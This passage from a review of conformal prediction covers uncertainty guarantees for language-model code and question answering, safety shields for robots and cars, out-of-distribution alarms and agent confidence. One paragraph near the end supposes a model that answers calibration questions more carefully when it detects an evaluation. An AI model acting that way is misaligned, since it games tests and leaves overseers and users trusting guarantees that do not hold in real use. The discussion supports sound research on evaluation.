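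Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on database queries from PICARD and on Python from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. With ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm deleted about 45% of the syntax tree for queries and 55% for Python. A simpler method that repeatedly deleted the least likely piece removed 55% and 65%. Both methods met the coverage target. The models' single best programs already matched the recorded ones about 70% and 74% of the time, so raising coverage to 85% meant deleting roughly half of the code.

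### Two objections to the partial programs

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, object that nesting forces needless deletions. Suppose a program has one branch with a single unit of probability 0.6 and another with three units of probability 0.8 each, and the user allows one hole. If the minimum is 0.5, the algorithm deletes the single unit, since the other three multiply to 0.51. If the minimum is 0.55, the smallest sufficient deletion would be the branch of three, which leaves the single unit in place. But nesting requires the single unit to stay deleted, so the one hole has to cover the whole program.

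Another objection to the older method is that it counts only one program as correct. A programmer can add up a list with either a loop or a built-in function. If the recorded program uses the loop, the older method treats the built-in function as an error and learns to delete more code than necessary.

Their own method drops the nesting. The miss rate may then go up or down as the threshold changes, so they test each threshold separately. They calculate how likely so few calibration misses would be if the true miss rate were above ε, using the same binomial tail as the PAC rule with an extra safety factor. The threshold passes if this probability is low enough. The tests start where the method deletes most of the code and move towards thresholds that keep more, stopping at the first failure. This order keeps the total chance of wrongly passing a threshold below δ.

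For every calibration problem, Xu and colleagues sample 20 more programs from the model and run them on test cases. Those that pass count as additional correct answers, and a partial program is a hit if it can be completed into any of them.

At ε = 0.15, the method deleted 24.5% less code than the best competitor on MBPP and 20.3% less on APPS, two collections of Python problems. The method deleted more code when the researchers sampled only one additional program per problem, so part of this gain comes from the broader definition of correctness. That definition is reasonable, but under the guarantee, a program that passes a handful of tests counts as correct even if it fails on other inputs. The partial programs can also leave a programmer little to work with. At ε = 0.1 on MBPP, the method deleted 82% of the syntax tree.

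### Questions answered from retrieved documents

*TRAQ* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2023) samples many answers and groups them by meaning, because ordinary language has no syntax tree that would let a few holes stand for all the right answers. It is designed for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Such a system can fail by missing the right passage or by answering wrongly from it, so TRAQ divides the tolerated miss rate, ε, between the two. With ε = 10%, it might allow 4% for the search and 6% for the answer, which keeps the chance that at least one fails to at most 10%.

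The search component scores each passage on how well it fits the question. TRAQ calibrates a threshold on these scores and keeps every passage above it. For each of these passages, the language model generates 30 answers. Two answers belong to the same group if their word overlap is high or if another model classifies each as implying the other. A group's score is its share of the 30 answers, so a meaning that appears 12 times scores 0.4. TRAQ keeps the groups that score above a second threshold, and the prediction set is the union of these groups across all the passages. This works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, but with the typical 15 passages, the model has to generate 450 answers to a single question.

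One test question was who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. A correct answer is James Mason, her co-star in the 1954 film. The ordinary system, which used only the top passage, returned Gary Busey, Judy Garland and Barbra Streisand. Busey and Streisand appeared in the 1976 remake. TRAQ's set was Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. It contains the right name, but the user still has to work out which of the five it is.

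The researchers tested TRAQ with GPT-3.5 on four datasets and with Llama-2-7B on three of them, at coverage targets from 50% to 90%. Average coverage met the targets and often exceeded them, because the models sometimes found the right answer in a passage other than the intended one. The table gives the average number of different meanings per set at 90% coverage, with δ = 0.1 in the PAC columns.

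| Dataset | GPT-3.5, marginal | GPT-3.5, PAC | Llama-2, marginal | Llama-2, PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8.9 | 16.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Natural Questions | 10.3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 21.5 |
| TriviaQA | 5.9 | 7.2 | 117.9 | 145.2 |
| SQuAD | 12.6 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 21.9 |

Searching for the best way to divide ε made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at the two highest targets, but most sets are still too long to serve as answers. On TriviaQA, Llama-2's sets grew from 15 meanings at 80% coverage to 118 at 90%.

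These results also depend on which questions the researchers used. For each dataset, they selected 1,000 questions for which the search's top 20 passages included the right one and the model's 30 samples included a correct answer. On BioASQ, the search found the right passage for only 75.7% of test questions. Covering 90% of those would mean covering about 68% of all questions, although the model may answer some of the others correctly from another passage. An appendix describes a classifier that predicts whether GPT-3.5 can answer a question and adds "I do not know" to the set when the model may be unable to. For questions the model cannot answer, this entry counts as correct.

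The test for a correct answer was also lenient. An answer passed if its Rouge-1 score, which measures the words it shares with the recorded answer, was above 0.3. If the recorded answer is "James Mason", the wrong answer "James Brown" would pass with a score of 0.5 because it shares one of the two words. But "James Mason played Norman Maine opposite Judy Garland in the 1954 film" is right and scores only 0.29 on the usual version of the measure, because most of its words are not in the recorded answer. The coverage figures are therefore based on word overlap, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer is true.

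### Comparing measures of uncertainty by rank

The choice of cut-off can change which measure of uncertainty looks best. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a largely Penn team that includes Lee, Bastani and Dobriban, compared several measures for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. Negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gave its own answer a low probability, looked worse than the others when the cut-off for a correct answer was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. The measures also use different scales, as some run from 0 to 1 while others can exceed 100.

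The researchers propose rank-calibration, which needs no cut-off and ignores the scale. It asks only that answers with lower uncertainty be better on average. Let U be the uncertainty of an answer and reg(u) the average quality of answers with uncertainty u. The measure is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u)).

An answer among the 10% least uncertain should have an expected quality in the top 10%. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between an answer's rank by uncertainty, counted from the least uncertain, and its rank by expected quality, counted from the best, with both ranks expressed as fractions. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a measure that carries no information about quality.

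In practice, the user sorts the answers into equal groups by uncertainty and compares each group's rank in uncertainty with its rank in quality. Suppose five groups, from least to most uncertain, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The second and third groups are in the wrong order. Each is one place off out of a possible four, a gap of 0.25, and the other three groups have no gap. The error is the average gap over the five groups, 0.10.

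For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the error was 0.038 for negative log-likelihood and 0.151 for eccentricity, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For the chat version of Llama-2, the best measure depends on the dataset. In the table, semantic entropy is high when the model's answers spread over many meanings, and average dissimilarity compares the sampled answers in pairs. Quality here is a word-overlap score without a cut-off.

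| Measure | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.022 | 0.211 | 0.053 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.210 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| Eccentricity | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.304 |

Negative log-likelihood was the best of the four on TriviaQA and SQuAD but one of the worst on Natural Questions, so a user should check a measure on the questions that matter to them. To repair a poor ranking, Huang and colleagues replaced each uncertainty value with one based on the average quality of its group, which cut the error of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA from 0.059 to 0.026.

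Rank-calibration is a measurement and doesn't guarantee coverage. A model could rank its answers perfectly and still be wrong on half of those it ranked as most certain. Rank-calibration can help a user choose a score function, but choosing the threshold still requires a calibration set. Removing the cut-off doesn't make word overlap a better measure of truth.

### Answers that the model never produces

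If none of a model's 30 samples is acceptable, no score function or threshold can put a correct answer into a set built from them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call this limit the minimum achievable risk level. To estimate it, the user samples a fixed number of answers to each of n calibration questions, counts the questions with no acceptable answer, and divides by n + 1. With 1,000 questions and 80 such failures, the level is 80/1,001, or about 8%, so the user cannot get ε = 5%. The method's threshold rule adds one failure as a margin, which makes 81/1,001 the smallest ε it can use. At that ε or higher, the method guarantees marginal coverage for all questions of the same kind, including those that TRAQ's experiments left out.

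According to *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), the only ways to lower the limit are to draw more samples, change how the model generates them, or change how the method combines them. The limit also depends heavily on the definition of a correct answer. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B failed to produce any acceptable answer to TriviaQA questions, using stricter and looser requirements for how similar an answer had to be to the recorded one.

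| Required similarity | No acceptable answer in 5 samples | No acceptable answer in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |

In Hu and colleagues' analysis, the total miss rate is at most the rate of sampling failures plus the rate at which the threshold removes the acceptable answers that were sampled. With 20 samples and ε = 10%, the threshold can add up to 9.6 percentage points of misses under the loosest requirement and 2.4 under the strictest. To control the misses caused by the threshold, they must also assume that the model's uncertainty about recorded answers in calibration behaves like its uncertainty about acceptable samples in use.

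The theorems apply to any model, but the experimental results depend on the model tested. Codex, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are now obsolete, and the 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used open models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are far behind the best models of 2026. Better models will probably give smaller sets on the same questions, since they produce a correct answer more often. TRAQ's sets were smaller with GPT-3.5 than with Llama-2 on all three datasets where both were tested, and Xu and colleagues got better results with the stronger of their two specialized coding models.

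A set can also cover cases where the correct answer is missing from the model's outputs. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a Penn study that the ASSET Center helped fund, adds an "everything else" label for every answer the model has not produced. A set with this label is always correct but gives little information, so the aim is to use the label as rarely as possible.

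The method relies on the missing mass, which is the probability that the true answer is not among the samples. The classical Good–Turing formula estimates it as N₁/t, where t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Noorani and colleagues derive a similar estimate for how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice. Suppose ten samples contain one answer five times, another twice and three others once each. The estimated missing mass is 3/10, and another sample would reduce it by about 2/100. The method stops sampling when this estimated reduction falls below a limit, which leaves more of the sampling budget for harder questions.

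Each sampled answer then gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability. "Everything else" gets a score of 2 minus the missing mass, so it scores 1.7 in the example. Answers with lower scores enter the set first, so "everything else" enters only after all the sampled answers, and it enters at a lower threshold when the missing mass is larger. Calibration sets the threshold in the usual way and gives marginal coverage at any ε.

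The researchers compared the method with two earlier ones, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the same label to both. All three used the same average number of samples. The table shows how often each needed "everything else".

| Task | Target coverage | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
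| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On the mathematics problems, actual coverage was 95% and 16% of the sets contained the label, so at least 79% of the sets explicitly included the right answer. These tasks have short, definite answers, and the researchers counted only exact matches after removing differences such as capitalization, so the coverage figures are easier to trust than those based on word overlap.

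The estimates are unreliable after a few samples. If the first three answers all differ, N₂ is zero and the formula predicts no gain from a fourth sample, although most possible answers may still be unseen. Unreliable estimates, like a poor score function, make the sets less informative but don't reduce their coverage.

Confident mistakes are harder to handle. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, N₁ is zero and so is the estimated missing mass, even though the true answer is missing. In calibration, such a question gets a score of 2, the highest possible. If more than a fraction ε of the calibration questions are like this, the threshold rises to 2 and every set includes "everything else". If fewer are, the method can still meet its target, but a user who asks one of these questions may get a set containing only a wrong answer, with no sign that anything is missing.

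## From a coverage guarantee to a safety guarantee

Whether prediction sets make a system safe depends on how the system uses them. Park and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose neural network predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The prediction set holds many possible paths, and the car avoids all of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The set contains the true path with probability at least 1 − ε.
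2. The car acts only in ways that are safe for every path in the set.
3. Each decision is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

The conclusion follows from the premises even if the network is inaccurate. However, it applies to only one decision, and there is still a risk δ that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

### Bounds on a network's confidence

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied similar reasoning to a working system. Its method gives the user an interval for the probability that the network's top answer is right. The user sorts the calibration examples into K bins by the network's confidence score, counts the correct answers in each bin, and computes an exact binomial interval with a failure chance of δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K intervals contain the true accuracy of their bins. For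 example, with 20 bins, δ = 0.01 and 900 correct answers out of 1,000 in one bin, that bin's interval runs from roughly 86% to 93%.

One application saves computing time by adding an early exit a quarter of the way through the ResNet101 classifier. Images that the early exit classifies with enough confidence skip the rest of the network. The user limits how much error this may add, here 2 percentage points, and calibration finds the lowest confidence threshold that stays within the limit. On ImageNet, the error rose from 22.3% to 23.3%, while arithmetic operations fell by 32%. A version that used the observed accuracies without intervals was even faster, but its 24.5% error exceeded the 24.3% limit.

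The other application is a robot that moves through simulated rooms and must not hit the furniture. A classifier looks at each camera image and estimates the probability that the robot can no longer stop safely. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the robot brakes and stays where it is. The chance of an unsafe run is at most

(share of runs that become unsafe without this shield) × (share of those that the shield fails to catch).

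The user computes an upper limit for each factor from calibration runs and picks the highest threshold that keeps the product below the tolerance, here 10%. The robot's original control policy was unsafe in about 70% of runs, so the shield could miss at most one in seven of those. The shield met the target, although the robot reached its destination less often. A threshold of 0.5, chosen without calibration, did not meet the target. The version without intervals did about as well as the full method, so this experiment supports the shield more than the intervals. The researchers did not address the move from the simulator to a real robot.

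### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

All these bounds assume that the inputs resemble the calibration data. Lee's group has therefore also built alarms that go off when an input looks unfamiliar, so that the system can decline to make a prediction. For Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, the starting point is a network that learns, on familiar images, to recognize how an image has changed, for example by what angle someone rotated it. The network tends to do this worse on unfamiliar images, so its error can serve as a measure of strangeness. The method applies five random changes to a new image, adds up the errors, and compares the total with the totals for n calibration images:

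p = (number of calibration images with a total at least as high + 1) / (n + 1).

The alarm goes off if p is below ε. If 29 of the 999 calibration images have a total at least as high as the new image's, p is 3%, which sets off the alarm at ε = 5%.

The theorem guarantees that if a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε. It does not limit missed detections, which matter more for safety. The table shows how many unfamiliar images the method detected when CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was the familiar data and the false-alarm rate was 10%.

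| Unfamiliar images | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 99.97% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, other classes) | 48.7% |

The method missed about half of the CIFAR-100 images, which look much like the familiar ones. False alarms can also be a problem in a vehicle. At ten images a second, even a 5% false alarm rate can produce one every two seconds.

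*Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) addresses distribution shift in autonomous driving. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) concludes that distribution shift alarms have limited value, because an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to a safety violation. For example, a car may drive safely past a billboard it has never seen. The paper proposes monitoring safety directly.

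### Groups hidden in the average

The probability in the first premise is an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are adults and 10% are children, and the car's sets miss the true path for 2% of the adults and 80% of the children. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%, which is within a tolerance of 10% even though the sets fail for most children.

The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 29 labelled examples per group, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With only 29, the threshold has to cover every example, so the sets are likely to be large. At ε = 0.01 the minimum is 299. If the guarantee has to hold for ten groups at once, each can have a δ of only 0.005, and the minimum at ε = 0.1 rises to 51.

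Separate thresholds protect only groups the designers thought of, and the system must be able to tell which group a new case belongs to. Some groups also have too little data. According to the ASSET Center, Bastani has been training models on data from patients of African ancestry, an underserved group with higher rates of glaucoma, to find out where AI tools do and don't generalize.

Park and colleagues studied meta-learning, which adapts a model to new tasks from a few examples, and tested what happens when a group is missing from the calibration data. They predicted the risk of a heart attack from American telephone health surveys and treated each state's data for one year as a separate task, calibrating on 2015–2019 and testing on 2020. With one threshold from the pooled data, the miss rate exceeded 10% in more than a tenth of the trials. Their method computes a threshold for every calibration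 task, then applies the PAC rule again across tasks to find a threshold that is safe for most of them. It kept the miss rate within 10% in at least 90% of trials, using only ten labelled examples from each new task. The guarantee still allows up to a tenth of new tasks to exceed the limit.

### Many steps and many components

A car makes many decisions on one trip. If each has a 1% chance of a miss and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 decisions is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the misses depend on each other, the chance can be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

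Calibrating on whole trajectories avoids this problem. Each run is one example, which counts as a miss if anything in it goes wrong. Park and colleagues calibrated this way for the simulated half-cheetah and the indoor robot. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 299 runs. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be independent and the control policy must not change. The indoor robot's shield meets the second condition because it never hands control back after braking. Until it brakes, a shielded run is identical to an unshielded one, so data from unshielded runs remain valid.

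Errors also add up across the parts of a system. *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) builds a detector from three components, which propose image regions that may contain an object, detect whether the object is there, and locate it. The detector's error tolerance is the sum of theirs, with the region proposals counted twice because the other two components depend on them. A 5% tolerance for each component gives a total of 20%, the tolerance used in the paper's detection experiment. The guarantee applies to each object separately, so the chance of missing at least one pedestrian on a busy street can be higher. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than a quarter of the area the two cover together, which may not be precise enough for steering around someone.

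### When no action is safe for the whole set

The second premise requires an action that is safe whichever member of the set is true. Prediction sets can be too large for this. PS-W's sets covered 216 of 345 labels on infographics, and a set of pedestrian paths could similarly cover the whole road. The car can then only stop, which may be dangerous on a motorway. In medicine, there may be no treatment that is safe for every disease in the set. The indoor robot did not have this problem because it could always brake, provided it did so early enough.

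Even when a suitable action exists, it may not be the best choice. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) tests this on a simplified driving task, where the system judges from a photograph whether there are hazards close ahead, to the left or to the right. One rule picks the action with the best worst case inside the set. Its losses began to rise once ε exceeded about 0.03, and above that value an alternative rule gave lower losses with the same sets. A likely reason is that an action chosen only for the cases inside the set can do very badly in the cases outside it, which become more common as ε grows.

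The argument also depends on what the set contains, because coverage limits how often the truth is missing but not how much harm the other answers can do. Extra pedestrian paths make the car more cautious, but a chatbot's user may act on one of the extra answers. TRAQ's set for the question about *A Star Is Born* was valid and contained four wrong names. If the question had been about the dose of a drug, the set could have contained both the right dose and a fatal one.

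### When use differs from calibration

The data a system meets in use can also differ from its calibration data because of the system's own actions. Pedestrians react to cars, so a car that drives more cautiously than the one that collected the data will meet different behaviour. Adversaries can also cause a difference. Park and colleagues' founding paper and their work on confidence bounds both explicitly exclude inputs designed to fool the network.

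A model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation would cause the same problem, though this is an inference from the theorems' assumptions, not a finding of the Penn papers. If the model answers calibration questions more carefully than users' questions, its scores describe only its behaviour under test. A larger calibration set of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The user would need calibration examples that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

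### Language-model agents

Agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, for example by searching the web or changing a database. The problem of repeated decisions is especially serious for agents because each step depends on the earlier ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use a coin toss to show that good confidence estimates for single steps are little help in estimating the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an agent takes two steps, which both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Confidence of 50% is exactly right for each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the true chance of completing the task is 50%. If one step instead succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the true chance is zero.

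In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

An agent's failure is also hard to predict early. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open models to state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. They used the AUROC to measure how well this confidence separated successes from failures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.85 at the final step. Halfway through, stated confidence and every measure based on the model's word probabilities scored at most 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%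 of the way through.

One reason is that agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs and averaged 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence in a search path it later abandons has little bearing on its final answer. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway.

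That advice suits a research report, which a user can discard, but not an agent that has already made a costly booking or deleted records. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three common uncertainty measures on customer-service tasks, in which agents can take such actions. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, the measures' AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. The researchers averaged each measure over the whole conversation, which may partly explain why the results were worse than Li and colleagues' final-step figure. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may estimate their own uncertainty better.

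A company could still calibrate on complete agent tasks and get a valid guarantee, as long as new tasks resemble the ones it calibrated on. But with such weak early signals, a threshold strict enough to stop most failing runs in time would also stop many that would have succeeded.

### How far to trust a statistical guarantee

In the ethics statement of their paper on covariate shift, Park and colleagues at Penn warn that users "may overly trust the prediction sets" if they don't understand the limitations, for example that the guarantee holds only with high probability. The paper on meta-learning contains a similar warning about users who don't understand the assumptions.

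In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann and Deshmukh are more confident and describe the method as a source of "practical safety guarantees" for autonomous systems. They aim to put a lower limit on the probability that a system's behaviour satisfies a formal specification, such as never coming within a metre of a person. They argue that older verification methods either don't scale to large learned systems or are too conservative, whereas conformal prediction is simple and makes no assumptions about the predictor. Lindemann also presented this approach in *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*, a talk in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly series on AI with quantitative safety guarantees.

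The ASSET Center itself is more sceptical. In announcing its 2025 fellowships, it wrote that machine-learning algorithms can offer statistical guarantees but "do not always provide the predictable behavior required for high-risk applications".

Much of this disagreement is about how rare failures must be. A known miss rate of 1% is useful for a system that sorts photographs or refers uncertain cases to a doctor, but it is far too high for a car that makes thousands of decisions a day, if each miss could kill someone. A user needs about three million independent labelled examples to guarantee a miss rate below one in a million at δ = 0.05, however good the network is.

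### From research to use

There appears to be no public record of a hospital, carmaker or chatbot company using the Penn group's prediction sets in routine service. When Bastani described the chatbot add-on in 2023, it was still in development.

The medical work is at the research stage. Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024) reports a four-year, $7 million award from ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. Alur leads the project, which aims to combine models learned from data with logical reasoning to predict how patients with breast cancer, heart attacks or sepsis will respond to treatment. The announcement doesn't mention prediction sets. The researchers consider current systems neither transparent nor accurate enough for clinical use.

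The vehicle safety monitor is also a research project. Vivian Lin, a doctoral student whom Lee advises, was developing it in 2025 with support from Amazon Web Services. Outside Penn, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, used conformal prediction to check the safety of planned routes around other moving agents, first in simulations with real driving data and then in an experiment with physical Boeing vehicles.
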